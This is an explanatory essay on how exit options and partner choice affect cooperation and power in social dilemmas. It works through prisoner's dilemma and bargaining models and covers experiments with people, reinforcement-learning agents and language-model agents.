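# Exit options and partner choice as sources of power in learned cooperation

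## Leaving, choosing partners and the power they give

An exit option is the ability to end or refuse an interaction, and partner choice is the ability to select whom to interact with. Both let people deal with cheats without police or courts, as when the customers of a dishonest shop go elsewhere. Computer scientists have given artificial agents the same freedoms in experiments to see whether they come to cooperate. Some of these agents are programs that learn from reward, and others are language models acting on written instructions. The freedom to leave can also give power over honest partners. For example, a supermarket that can buy its milk anywhere has power over a farmer with no other buyer, even if the farmer has never delivered late. It is an empirical question whether trained agents, and people in laboratory experiments, use this freedom to protect themselves against cheats or to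 put pressure on honest partners.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Most of these experiments use a social dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried the game on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make it easier to follow.

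Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, with payoffs from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

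Cooperation is more likely when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can respond to the other's last move. Tit-for-Tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. This punishes a partner who defects, but only if the partner stays for another round.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version in which each player has one unit to keep or put into a common pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally among all three. Each player ends up with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A lone free rider gets 2, while the two contributors get 1 each. Every unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it. Leaving is also less precise in a group than in a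 pair, because a contributor who leaves to get away from the free rider also leaves the other contributor.

### The outside option

An agent's outside option is the payoff it expects if it leaves. Suppose that either player in the prisoner's dilemma can decline to play, and that both then get 2. One player's payoffs now look like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
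| Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Leave | 2 | 2 |

Leaving is better than mutual defection, which gives each player 1, but not better than mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. A player does best by leaving a partner who is going to defect, so defection is no longer the best response to every move.

If everyone has the same expectations about others, wary cooperators will stay out of the game before defectors do. Staying out is worth 2. A player who means to cooperate earns 3 if the other player cooperates and 0 if not, so playing is worth more than staying out only if the chance of meeting a cooperator is above two in three. A player who means to defect earns 5 or 1, so a chance of just over one in four is enough. But expectations aren't equal, and this may keep cooperators in the game. The experimenters Orbell and Dawes, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued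 that people judge others by themselves, so cooperators are readier to play because they expect cooperation.

In this game, the experimenter sets the outside option at 2. In many experiments with trained agents, a leaver instead gets another partner, and its outside option is the payoff it can expect with that partner. If two thirds of the agents in the pool cooperate with strangers, a leaver can expect 2 points in the next round by cooperating and about 3.7 by defecting.

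Outside options can also differ for reasons unrelated to how agents behave. Suppose two partners both cooperate and earn 3 points a round, but one could get 2 elsewhere and the other 0. If they split up, the first would lose 1 point a round and the second 3. This loss measures how much an agent depends on its partner, and the partner's power over it grows with the loss.

### Who can leave, who can refuse, and what they know

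Experiments on "partner choice" differ considerably in what agents can do. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let either partner break off a match, after which the program pairs both at random with other free agents. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let either of two language models end a match and go on to the next opponent. In both designs, every agent can leave. When only one side can leave, only that side can threaten to, as when an employer can dismiss a worker whose contract forbids quitting. Much the same imbalance can arise when both partners are free to leave but only one has anywhere to go.

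Letting everyone leave has mixed effects on cooperation, even between equals. In *Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Boone and Macy (1999) had people play a card game with the structure of the dilemma. In their first experiment, an exit option made players less dependent on each other and better able to play with the partners they wanted. Dependence raised cooperation among some players and selectivity raised it among others, but the exit option didn't change the overall rate. Because the players' dependence was mutual, the result doesn't show how a partner who can't leave fares against one who can.

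The word "unilateral" can mislead about consent. Unilateral exit means either partner can leave alone, so a partnership lasts only by mutual consent. Unilateral *choice* is nearly the opposite, because one agent's wish is enough to make the match. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) studied selfish learners who select their partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues) adopts that mechanism and specifies that the selected agent cannot refuse.

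The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which agents cannot refuse a partner and learn from past payoffs whom to pick. Both cooperators and defectors end up picking cooperators. With Axelrod's payoffs and a population that is half cooperators, a cooperator plays three games a round on average: one with the cooperator it picked, one with a cooperator who picked it, and one with a defector who picked it. It earns 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points. A defector plays only the game it picked and earns 5. Cooperators earn more only because they play more games. They average 2 points per game to the defector's 5, so their advantage would vanish if every agent had time for only one game a round.

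Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared the rules in an experiment with people. Under each rule, 21 students played repeated games with six partners at a time. Mutual cooperation paid 5, mutual defection −1, and staying out 0.

| Rule for making a match | Cooperated | Defected | No game | Cooperation in games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
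| No choice, everyone plays | 36% | 64% | – | 36% |
| One partner's wish is enough | 38% | 26% | 36% | 58% |
| Both must agree | 25% | 20% | 54% | 51% |

Requiring consent gave the least defection and also the least total cooperation, because more than half of the possible games never took place. Hauk and Nagel argue that a player can't win back a departed partner by behaving well, whereas under the one-wish rule a player can still insist on another round and cooperate in it. Both players had equal rights even under that rule, so it is not a case of one-sided power. Hauk and Nagel's ranking of the rules may also depend on the experiment's design. *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), another experiment with people, found that partner choice by mutual consent strongly increased cooperation and allowed long-lasting reciprocal partnerships.

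What agents know about a new partner matters at least as much. Models range from those where agents choose partners using a record of everyone's last move to those where they leave and take whoever comes. Leung and colleagues worked between these extremes. When their learners remembered only how others had treated them personally, the most common outcome was one agent defecting on a cooperator. When a single randomly chosen onlooker also saw and remembered each game, mutual cooperation rose above 90%. Agents rematched at random may also know something about their new partner. In Leung and Turrini's model, they see the partner's last move, even though it was against somebody else. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) drops this assumption.

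A partner's record seems to be much less useful when players can't refuse that partner, at least for language models. Tewolde and colleagues scored groups of models on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. Models that kept the same partner averaged 0.59. Other models got a random new partner each round and saw a history of that partner's recent games, but couldn't refuse to play. They averaged 0.32, and a fuller history lowered the score to 0.23.

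### Sorting, abandonment and exploitation

One response to gaining the freedom to move is *sorting*, in which an agent leaves uncooperative partners and stays with cooperative ones, so that cooperators end up together. For example, an agent stuck in mutual defection at 1 point a round leaves for an outside option of 2.

*Abandonment* means leaving a cooperative partner because it is weak or unproductive. For example, a partner may cooperate in every round but have poor tools, so that working together yields a payoff of 1.5 instead of 3. An agent with an outside option worth 2 would leave this partner just as it would leave an uncooperative one, so counting departures alone does not distinguish the two cases.

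*Exploitation* means staying with a dependent partner while cooperating less or taking a larger share. If the partner always cooperates and the agent defects every second round, the agent averages 4 points and the partner averages 1.5. The partner still does better to stay if its outside option is worth 0, but would do better to leave if it were worth 2.

A weaker partner here is one with a worse outside option, fewer resources or lower productivity. It may be fully cooperative, but it is easy to mistake for an uncooperative partner. In the public goods game, suppose that one member has half a unit and contributes all of it, while another has a whole unit and contributes half. Both contribute the same amount, so a third member who sees only the contributions can't tell the full cooperator from the partial free rider, and an agent that drops the lowest contributor will sometimes drop the poorest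 one.

Much of the research with learning agents cannot show how they would treat a weak partner, one who cooperates but produces little. Leung and Turrini, and Russell and colleagues, give every pair the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so their populations contain defectors but no weak partners. A high rate of cooperation in such a population is evidence about how agents sort cooperators from defectors.

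### How the two kinds of agent play

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no knowledge of the game and finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Leung and Turrini use Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a running estimate, for each situation and action, of the total reward that will follow. Their agents distinguish four situations: the partner cooperated or defected last time, and the decision at hand is whether to stay or how to play. After an action the agent corrects its estimate a little:

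new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, set at 0.05, and γ is the weight on future reward, set at 1. If the old estimate is 20, the reward is 3 and the best next estimate is 21, the new estimate is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (3 + 21) = 20.2. The agent mostly takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other. Leaving earns no reward in itself, so its estimate can rise only if good rounds tend to follow. Twenty such agents, each rewarded only for its own points, played 100,000 episodes of 20 rounds. Many learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators, a rule known as Out-for-Tat.

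A language-model agent has been trained on large amounts of text before the game starts, and it usually learns nothing permanent from playing, because only the text in its prompt changes. A program describes the game in a written prompt and reads the move from the model's reply. In Tonini and Galke's set-up, the prompt contains the rules, the payoffs, the match history and a goal, such as getting the highest personal score. It calls the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the model won't simply react to the word "cooperate". After each round, the program calculates the points, adds the round to the history and prompts the model again. Every five rounds, the model also drafts a plan, criticises it and revises it.

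The instructions given to a language model are part of the experiment. When Tonini and Galke divided the players into two teams and added the team's score to the goal, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 cooperated in 43% of rounds instead of 21%, although everyone still played everyone. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points. In one-shot dilemmas, the five newer models nearly always defected, while the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated. A reinforcement learner is selfish because of its reward, but a language model may be selfish because of a sentence in the prompt, its earlier training or both, which complicates any comparison with people.

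### Three views of exit

One view is that the option to leave makes cooperation the better policy even for selfish players, because defectors lose their partners while cooperators keep theirs. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a model in which players can leave their partners. In the model, this option raises cooperation on balance, partly by bringing similar partners together.

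Another view is that being able to leave gives an agent power over a partner that depends on it, and that this power comes from the gap between their outside options. An agent that can easily replace its partner may abandon it or take more from it, however well the partner behaves.

Another view is that exit helps free riders move on to new partners. A defector who takes 5 points from a cooperator and leaves at once never faces that cooperator's revenge. Russell and colleagues point out that an agent in a large anonymous population can do this repeatedly, because the next partner has no way of knowing about the earlier defections.

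## The view that exit brings cooperators together

Cooperators do well when they mostly play with each other and badly when they mostly play with defectors. The case for exit is that it sorts players, keeping cooperators together most of the time even if players meet at random. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* credits Tullock with pointing out in 1985 that the freedom to leave an exploitative relationship may solve the prisoner's dilemma.

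Most later models of this idea are evolutionary. Each simulated individual follows an inherited rule, and rules that earn more points spread through the population. The individuals don't have to reason about the game.

### The walk-away rule

One of the simplest such rules, which Aktipis studied in a 2004 paper, is to stay with a partner who cooperates and walk away from one who defects. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where individuals move around in space, only pairs of cooperators were stable. Exploiters still earned the most in any single round with a cooperator, but they had fewer such rounds because they spent more time alone. Cooperators could therefore earn more than exploiters overall.

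In the models that Aktipis and Pepper (2009) describe in *The simplicity of cooperation*, individuals can follow the rule without knowing who defected. They leave any region where their returns are low. Defectors lower the returns of everyone around them, so groups with defectors break up sooner than groups of cooperators. Aktipis (2016) reports that in a group version of the model, leaving uncooperative groups can favour the evolution of cooperation, even though a leaver also leaves behind any cooperators in the group.

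Researchers have proposed much the same rule several times. The rule is to leave a partner who defects. It appeared as CONCO in 1989, as Out-for-Tat in a 1993 paper by Hayashi, and as MOTH ("my way or the highway") in 2006. Hayashi and Yamagishi returned to partner choice in *Selective Play* (1998). The name Out-for-Tat plays on Tit-for-Tat, which answers defection with defection. Whether Out-for-Tat or Tit-for-Tat does better depends on the setting. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, early models favoured rules like Tit-for-Tat because players couldn't switch partners.

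### A model worked through

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2010), in *The option to leave*, called the general mechanism conditional dissociation, meaning that a player leaves or stays depending on what the partner did. Players in that model could also change how they played within a partnership, which made it hard to tell how much of the cooperation was due to leaving. In *Leave and let leave* (2014), the same three researchers removed this complication by having each player either always cooperate or always defect. A strategy also specifies whether to stay or leave if the partner cooperates and if the partner defects, which gives eight strategies in total. Players without a partner enter a pool and are paired at random. Some players die after each round, and their replacements copy existing strategies in proportion to how much those strategies earn.

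The model is easy to solve by hand with only the two types that matter most in the end: cooperators who play Out-for-Tat and defectors who leave other defectors. Suppose that two cooperators who have just played a round stay together for another with probability 0.9, which is the chance that both survive if players live for about 20 rounds on average. All other pairs split after one round because at least one player always wants to leave. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and p is the share of cooperators in the pool.

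A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability p. Their partnership has a 1 in 10 chance of ending after each round, so it lasts 10 rounds on average and earns each of them 30 points. With probability 1 − p, the cooperator meets a defector instead, plays one round and gets nothing. So for an average partnership:

points = 30 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 30p

rounds = 10 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 9p + 1

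Dividing points by rounds gives the cooperator's long-run earnings, which are 30p/(9p + 1) per round.

Each of a defector's partnerships lasts exactly one round and earns it 5 points against a cooperator or 1 against another defector. A defector therefore earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 points per round on average.

| Cooperators in the pool | Cooperators in the whole population | Cooperator's points per round | Defector's points per round |
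|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 41% | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| 40% | 76% | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 60% | 91% | 2.81 | 3.40 |

To find where the two types earn the same, set 30p/(9p + 1) equal to 4p + 1 and multiply out:

30p = (4p + 1)(9p + 1) = 36p² + 13p + 1

36p² − 17p + 1 = 0

p = (17 ± √145)/72, which is about 0.07 or 0.40

Cooperators earn more than defectors when p is between these two values, and less when it is outside them.

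The upper value, 0.40, is stable. If p rises slightly above it, defectors earn more than cooperators and spread, which brings p back down. If p falls slightly below it, cooperators earn more and p goes back up. The lower value, 0.07, is unstable. A population that falls below it loses its remaining cooperators, and one that rises above it moves towards 0.40.

When cooperators make up 40% of the pool, they make up a much larger share of the population, because most of them are already in partnerships and not looking for a partner. Out of every 100 players who leave the pool in new pairs, about 40 are cooperators, whose partnerships last 9 × 0.403 + 1 = 4.63 rounds on average. The other 60 are defectors, whose partnerships last one round. Cooperators therefore play about 187 rounds for every 60 that defectors play, so they make up 187/247, or about 76%, of the population at any moment. By Izquierdo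 and colleagues' formula, 66% of all players are in cooperating pairs.

Defectors are 24% of the population but 60% of the pool, so a defector who has just lost a partner will probably meet another defector next, which keeps defectors in check. Izquierdo and colleagues compare the concentration of defectors in the pool to Gresham's law, by which people spend worn banknotes and keep good ones, so most of the notes changing hands are bad.

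Graser and colleagues measure sorting as a cooperator's chance of playing with a cooperator minus a defector's chance of doing so. In the stable mixture, cooperators spend 87% of their rounds with other cooperators and defectors spend 40% of theirs with cooperators, so the measure is 0.47. If nobody could leave, the measure would be 0. A defector would then earn 4q + 1 and a cooperator 3q, where q is the share of cooperators in the population, so defectors would earn more at every value of q.

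This can happen even if players know nothing about strangers and don't care about anyone else. A cooperator risks little with each new partner. If it meets a defector, it gets 0 for one round instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. If it meets a cooperator, it gets 3 points a round for as long as the partnership lasts.

The gamble is worth taking only if good partnerships last long enough. With these payoffs, the stable mixture exists only if the probability that two cooperators stay together after each round is above about 0.83, or about six rounds on average. If they stay together for 100 rounds on average, cooperators make up 98% of the population. Some defectors always remain, because the fewer there are, the safer it is to trust strangers and the more a defector can earn from them. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* describes an experiment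 with people on this kind of mixture.

Izquierdo and colleagues also simulated all eight strategies together, with 400 players and a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator. When players lived for 5 rounds on average, defection took over from every starting point. When they lived for 50, substantial cooperation developed from every starting point. One of these runs began with naive cooperators, who never left a partner. Defectors invaded and exploited them, but as the naive cooperators died out, the defectors had fewer victims and Out-for-Tat players took over. Random changes of strategy kept cooperation lower than the theory predicts. With lives of 20 rounds, 68% of pairs cooperated instead of the predicted 86%.

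### What the model assumes

Partners in the model are equally productive, so a low payoff can only mean that the partner defected. Out-for-Tat, which depends on what the partner did, therefore leads to the same choices as a rule of leaving wherever returns are low. If some cooperators were less productive, an agent following Out-for-Tat would stay with them, while one following the returns rule would leave.

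Leavers also find a new partner immediately and without losing any payoff. Izquierdo and colleagues found that their conclusions still hold when rematching is delayed, since defectors separate more often and so lose more from the delays. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb found that letting players in their model end their association improves the prospects for cooperation if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. This makes sense because someone who does badly alone can't credibly threaten to leave a defector, and someone who does very well alone has no reason to stay with a cooperator.

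A less obvious assumption is that nobody makes mistakes. If cooperators in the worked model defect by accident in one round out of 20, and their partners leave in response, the chance of a cooperating pair continuing drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. With the payoffs adjusted for these accidents, cooperators earn less than defectors at every value of p. Leaving after any defection can therefore break up the partnerships that the rule depends on, at least when they are already fairly short.

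The strategies are also fixed and very simple, and the stable mixture doesn't survive if players can use more complicated ones. For example, a newcomer might defect in the first round with each partner, then leave if the partner cooperated, but stay and cooperate from then on if the partner also defected and stayed. It does exactly as well against the existing players as an ordinary defector does. But two such newcomers cooperate with each other after one round of mutual defection, so newcomers can replace the defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that if partnerships can last long enough, no finite mix of strategies is safe from every such chain of invasions.

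The population may never settle down, so the useful measure is average cooperation as strategies come and go. Graser and colleagues measured this in simulations where strategies could respond to a partner's past moves in almost any way. They ran the simulations with and without the option to leave, over a wide range of payoffs and continuation probabilities. Average cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, and it was not lower for any combination of payoffs and continuation probability. They caution against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on the range of payoffs included. But the result is stronger evidence for the view than the worked model is, because nobody built Out-for-Tat into the players. It also holds even though a population where everyone cooperates with strangers from the first round can't last, because roaming defectors would exploit it.

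Graser and colleagues also compared two strategies that differ only in how they punish. Both defect in the first round and then cooperate, but if the partner defects later, one leaves and the other stays and defects forever. Wherever cooperation prevails, the strategy that leaves earns more, because it may find a better partner, while the one that stays keeps getting the payoff for mutual defection. Staying to punish is better only when nearly everybody in the pool defects, and then both strategies do worse than pure defection.

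### How cooperation gets started

In the worked model, cooperators die out if they make up less than about 11% of the population, which corresponds to the lower value of 0.07 in the pool. The model is therefore better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it begins.

Graser and colleagues found one way cooperation can begin. When everybody defects, a player who defects and leaves earns the same as one who defects and stays, so leaving can become common by chance. Staying is then distinctive, and a newcomer who defects once, stays, and cooperates with anyone else who stayed will do better than the rest. Cooperation can also emerge from universal defection without the option to leave, but only if partnerships are likely to last long enough, which the route through leaving does not require.

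McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, found a more gradual way by making cooperation a matter of degree. Each individual in their model inherits both a level of cooperativeness and a minimum level it will accept in a partner (Bownds, 2008, *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*). Neither trait changes in response to how a partner behaves. An individual that finds its partner unacceptable can leave and take another at random.

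Suppose nobody in a population is very cooperative, but some individuals are slightly more cooperative than others. A slightly choosy individual benefits by leaving the stingiest partners. Once enough individuals are choosy, being a little more generous is beneficial too, because it keeps partners from leaving. As generous partners become more common, it becomes worthwhile to be even choosier. Choosiness and generosity therefore increase each other, without a large group of cooperators having to appear all at once. The process needs variation, since leaving is pointless if all partners are the same. It also needs time. Yam notes in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that the two traits rise together when individuals play many rounds, as they would if they had long lives.

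### Competing to be chosen

Choosiness can punish defectors, and it also gives cooperators a reason to outdo each other. In *Biological markets*, Noë and Hammerstein (1994) built a theory of cooperation between animals around this competition. They argued that the dominant models of the time concentrated on how to stop a partner from cheating, whereas animals often face the problem of getting the best offer from several possible partners. They deliberately left cheating out of their own model, which applies where a partner can't take back what it has offered, as when a plant grows food that attracts protective ants.

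They illustrated the idea with two imaginary animals. A snake, the "boa constructor", guards a nest in the desert, and a "shadowbird", whose tail can shade the nest, needs a guarded place for its own eggs. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. If the snake accepts it, the bird can raise the equivalent of six eggs, minus one for growing a short tail or three for a long one.

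With only one bird, the snake's preference for a long tail makes no difference. The snake would rather have four surviving eggs than two, so it accepts whatever bird turns up, and the bird grows a short tail and nets 5. With two birds, the snake can pick the one with the longer tail. If both have the same tail, each has an even chance of being accepted. The first bird's payoffs are then:

| | Other bird grows a short tail | Other bird grows a long tail |
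|---|---|---|
| Short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 3 | 0 |

The birds are in a prisoner's dilemma. A long tail is better whatever the other bird does, so both grow one and average 0, although they would average 2 if both kept short tails. The snake's ability to choose now gets it a better partner and six surviving eggs instead of four, but at the birds' expense.

Real animals behave in ways that fit this theory. Noë and Hammerstein cite male scorpionflies, which offer females an insect to eat before mating. Females turn down males with small prey when many males are offering, and accept any prey when few are. *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* reports what it calls the first experimental support for the theory, from fish that clean other fish. Client fish with access to several cleaners usually don't queue and don't come back if a cleaner ignores them, while clients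 with access to only one do queue or return.

Competition for partners promotes cooperation particularly well when agents can see how others have behaved. In simulations from *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, agents decided whom to help using a score based on past helping. Cooperation averaged 52% with randomly assigned partners and 96% when agents could choose their partners.

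But the competition only covers behaviour that others can observe. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, modelled an agent whose cooperative partner is at risk of dying or dropping out, and who can pay a cost *a* to make this less likely. If nobody will find out about the help, it is worth giving only if

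(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

Here b − c is what the agent gains from each round with its partner, w is the chance of another round, Δw is how much the help raises that chance, and f is the chance that the agent could replace a lost partner. Suppose each round is worth 2 points and w is 0.9, so the partnership is worth 20 points in total. Help that raises the partner's chance of surviving the round from 0.9 to 0.95 is worth 1 point to the agent if the partner is irreplaceable, 0.2 points if the agent has an 80% chance of finding a replacement, and nothing if a replacement is certain. Help that others can see usually becomes more worthwhile as partners become easier to replace, because it attracts new partners and keeps the current one. An agent with plenty of good alternatives may therefore be generous in public but have little reason to help a loyal partner in trouble when nobody is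 watching.

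## The view that exit gives power over dependent partners

An agent that can easily replace its partner could demand better terms, because the partner would lose more than the agent if they split up. Sociologists and economists have studied how much people with good alternatives can demand from partners who have none.

### Power and dependence

It means little to call someone powerful without adding over whom, argued the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

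power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account any losses from switching. If both earn 3 points a round together, but A could get 2 elsewhere and B nothing, A has more power. If neither had an alternative, they would be equally powerful. Emerson thought that two people who badly need each other can each have a great deal of control over what the other does, so equal power doesn't cancel out.

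Emerson's main illustration involves two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns deciding what to play. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A can now play with C whenever B is being difficult, while B still has only A. Emerson predicted that A would slowly begin to dominate B, without either of them necessarily understanding why. B would be left alone more often and would start agreeing to A's suggestions, and A would notice this.

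Power in this sense is a potential, and it shows only if A asks for something that B doesn't want to give. So if strong partners treat weak ones well in an experiment, they may have had no power, or they may have had it and made no demands.

Emerson also thought that lopsided relationships tend to change. B might lose interest in playing, find other playmates, or flatter A so that A values the friendship more. B and C might also deal with A together. Artificial agents often have fewer of these options. A reinforcement learner can't choose to value points less, and the experimenter's program usually determines which partners it can meet.

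The same reasoning applies to groups. The members a group values most are often welcome elsewhere, so they depend on it least. Emerson expected them to leave first unless the group kept them with status or other rewards. He also reported experimental evidence that people conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them.

The economist Albert Hirschman made a related argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. If the most demanding parents move their children from a poor state school to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to make it improve. The families who remain are worse off, although nobody has bargained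 with or threatened them.

A public goods game can show a simpler version of this loss. Suppose one of three players has two units, the others have one each, and all contribute everything. The pot grows from 4 to 6, and each player gets 2. The richer player would get 3 in a group where all three players had two units. If it leaves to join such a group, the two players left behind get only 1.5 each, even though they cooperated fully.

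### Dividing 100

Emerson's equations show who has the advantage but not how much it is worth. Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise, A can get 60 elsewhere and B gets nothing.

One way to divide the 100 is to share the gain over the outside options equally. Together the two have 100 − 60 = 40 more than they would apart, so each gets 20 on top of their outside option. A, whose outside option is 60, gets 80, and B, whose outside option is 0, gets 20. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in economics, gives this split if the outside options count as the payoffs from disagreement. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, considered this a naive way to treat outside options.

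They favoured an analysis of how the bargaining would proceed, which leads to what economists call the outside option principle. Without any outside options, two equally patient bargainers would settle on about 50 each. If A can get 60 elsewhere, B has to offer 60. B doesn't have to offer more, because A then has no reason to leave, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. If A could get only 40 elsewhere, A would lose 10 by leaving, and B could safely ignore the threat.

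| A's outside option | Sharing the gain equally (A–B) | Outside option principle (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 20 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |
| 80 | 90–10 | 80–20 |

The two rules differ on how A's alternatives affect B. If the parties share the gain equally, every improvement in A's alternatives leaves B with less. Under the outside option principle, A's alternatives make no difference until they are worth more than an equal share. Even then, B keeps the whole gain from the deal, despite having no alternative.

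Which rule applies depends on how the talks can end. Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to split 100, and each round of delay makes any later payoff worth 1% less. Without outside options, the proposer keeps x and offers the other 0.99x, just enough to make waiting pointless. Since x + 0.99x = 100, the proposer keeps 50.25.

If A can walk away with 60 whenever it turns down an offer from B, B must offer 60 and keeps 40. When it is A's turn to propose, B could refuse and get 40 a round later, which is worth 39.6 now, so A offers 39.6 and keeps 60.4. A gets between 60 and 60.4, depending on who goes first. If A's outside option were 40, A would never use it, because waiting to make the next offer is worth 0.99 × 50.25, or about 49.7.

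The equal sharing of gains makes more sense if the talks can collapse against the wishes of both sides. Suppose that delay costs nothing, but that after each refusal there is a 1% chance that the deal falls through, leaving A with 60 and B with nothing. Let x be what A gets when A makes the offer and y what A gets when B does. Each offer has to match what the other side would expect from refusing:

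y = 0.99x + 0.01 × 60

100 − x = 0.99 × (100 − y)

The solution is x = 80.1 and y = 79.9. B would lose much more than A if the talks collapsed, so B gives way even though the risk in each round is small. The equations are the same if A earns an income from its alternative while the talks continue. In a later experiment, *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) examined the difference between voluntary and forced breakdown.

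In the 1989 experiment, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared how well the two rules predicted what people would agree to. The outside option principle predicted better than the conventional rule, which is evidence against the idea that any alternative, however poor, gives a bargainer more. This comparison alone does not show that the principle's predictions were accurate.

*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance of termination and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, differences in behaviour tended to be larger where the theory predicted larger ones, so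 outside options mattered in roughly the expected direction.

### From bargaining to the prisoner's dilemma

One player in a prisoner's dilemma can take a larger share of the points by defecting some of the time, even though the players don't negotiate over a sum of money. Suppose again that A could get 2 points a round elsewhere and B could get 0. If B always cooperates and A defects in a fraction d of the rounds, A averages 3 + 2d points a round and B averages 3 − 3d.

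If neither player could leave, B could respond to a partner who defected too often by defecting as well, which would guarantee B at least 1 point a round. B would therefore have no reason to keep cooperating if A defected in more than two rounds out of three, because cooperating would then earn B an average of less than 1 point a round.

If A can leave, defecting back no longer protects B. A would earn only 1 point a round by staying with a partner who defects back, so it would leave for 2, and B would end up with 0. To maximize its points, B should therefore accept any treatment that gives it more than 0. If B keeps cooperating while A defects in nine rounds out of ten, B still averages 0.3 and A averages 4.8. The freedom to leave can thus help a defector avoid punishment by a partner it exploits, just as it can help a cooperator escape a defector.

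But taking this much makes A dependent on B. At 4.8 points a round, A would lose 2.8 if B left out of anger or carelessness, while B would lose only 0.3. If A defected in two rounds out of five, A would average 3.8 points and B 1.8, and each would lose 1.8 a round by parting. Self-interest alone doesn't require the players to settle on this arrangement, because many others also leave both better off than parting.

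### Using power without knowing it

Sociologists have tested Emerson's ideas mainly with exchange networks, in which each person can deal only with certain others. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The experimenters randomly assign each person a position to keep throughout. Pairs bargain over how to divide a fixed amount, making offers and counter-offers until they agree or run out of time. If they don't agree, both get nothing from that deal. In most of these experiments, a person can complete only one deal per round, so making a deal with one partner means turning down the others.

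*Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (Cook and Emerson, 1978) compared two kinds of network in which, as Neuhofer and colleagues explain, everyone had the same number of possible partners. All deals were equally valuable in the balanced network, while in the unbalanced one, deals with a central person were worth more than deals among the others. The earnings gap between the central person and the others shrank to a very low level in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one.

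The people in the experiment didn't know which position they occupied or how much power they had, but Cook and Emerson could still see the effects of position in their behaviour. The experiment is therefore a good test of Emerson's claim that nobody has to understand a power relationship for it to work. The participants' lack of knowledge also means the central people can't have set out to exploit a weakness they had recognised in the others.

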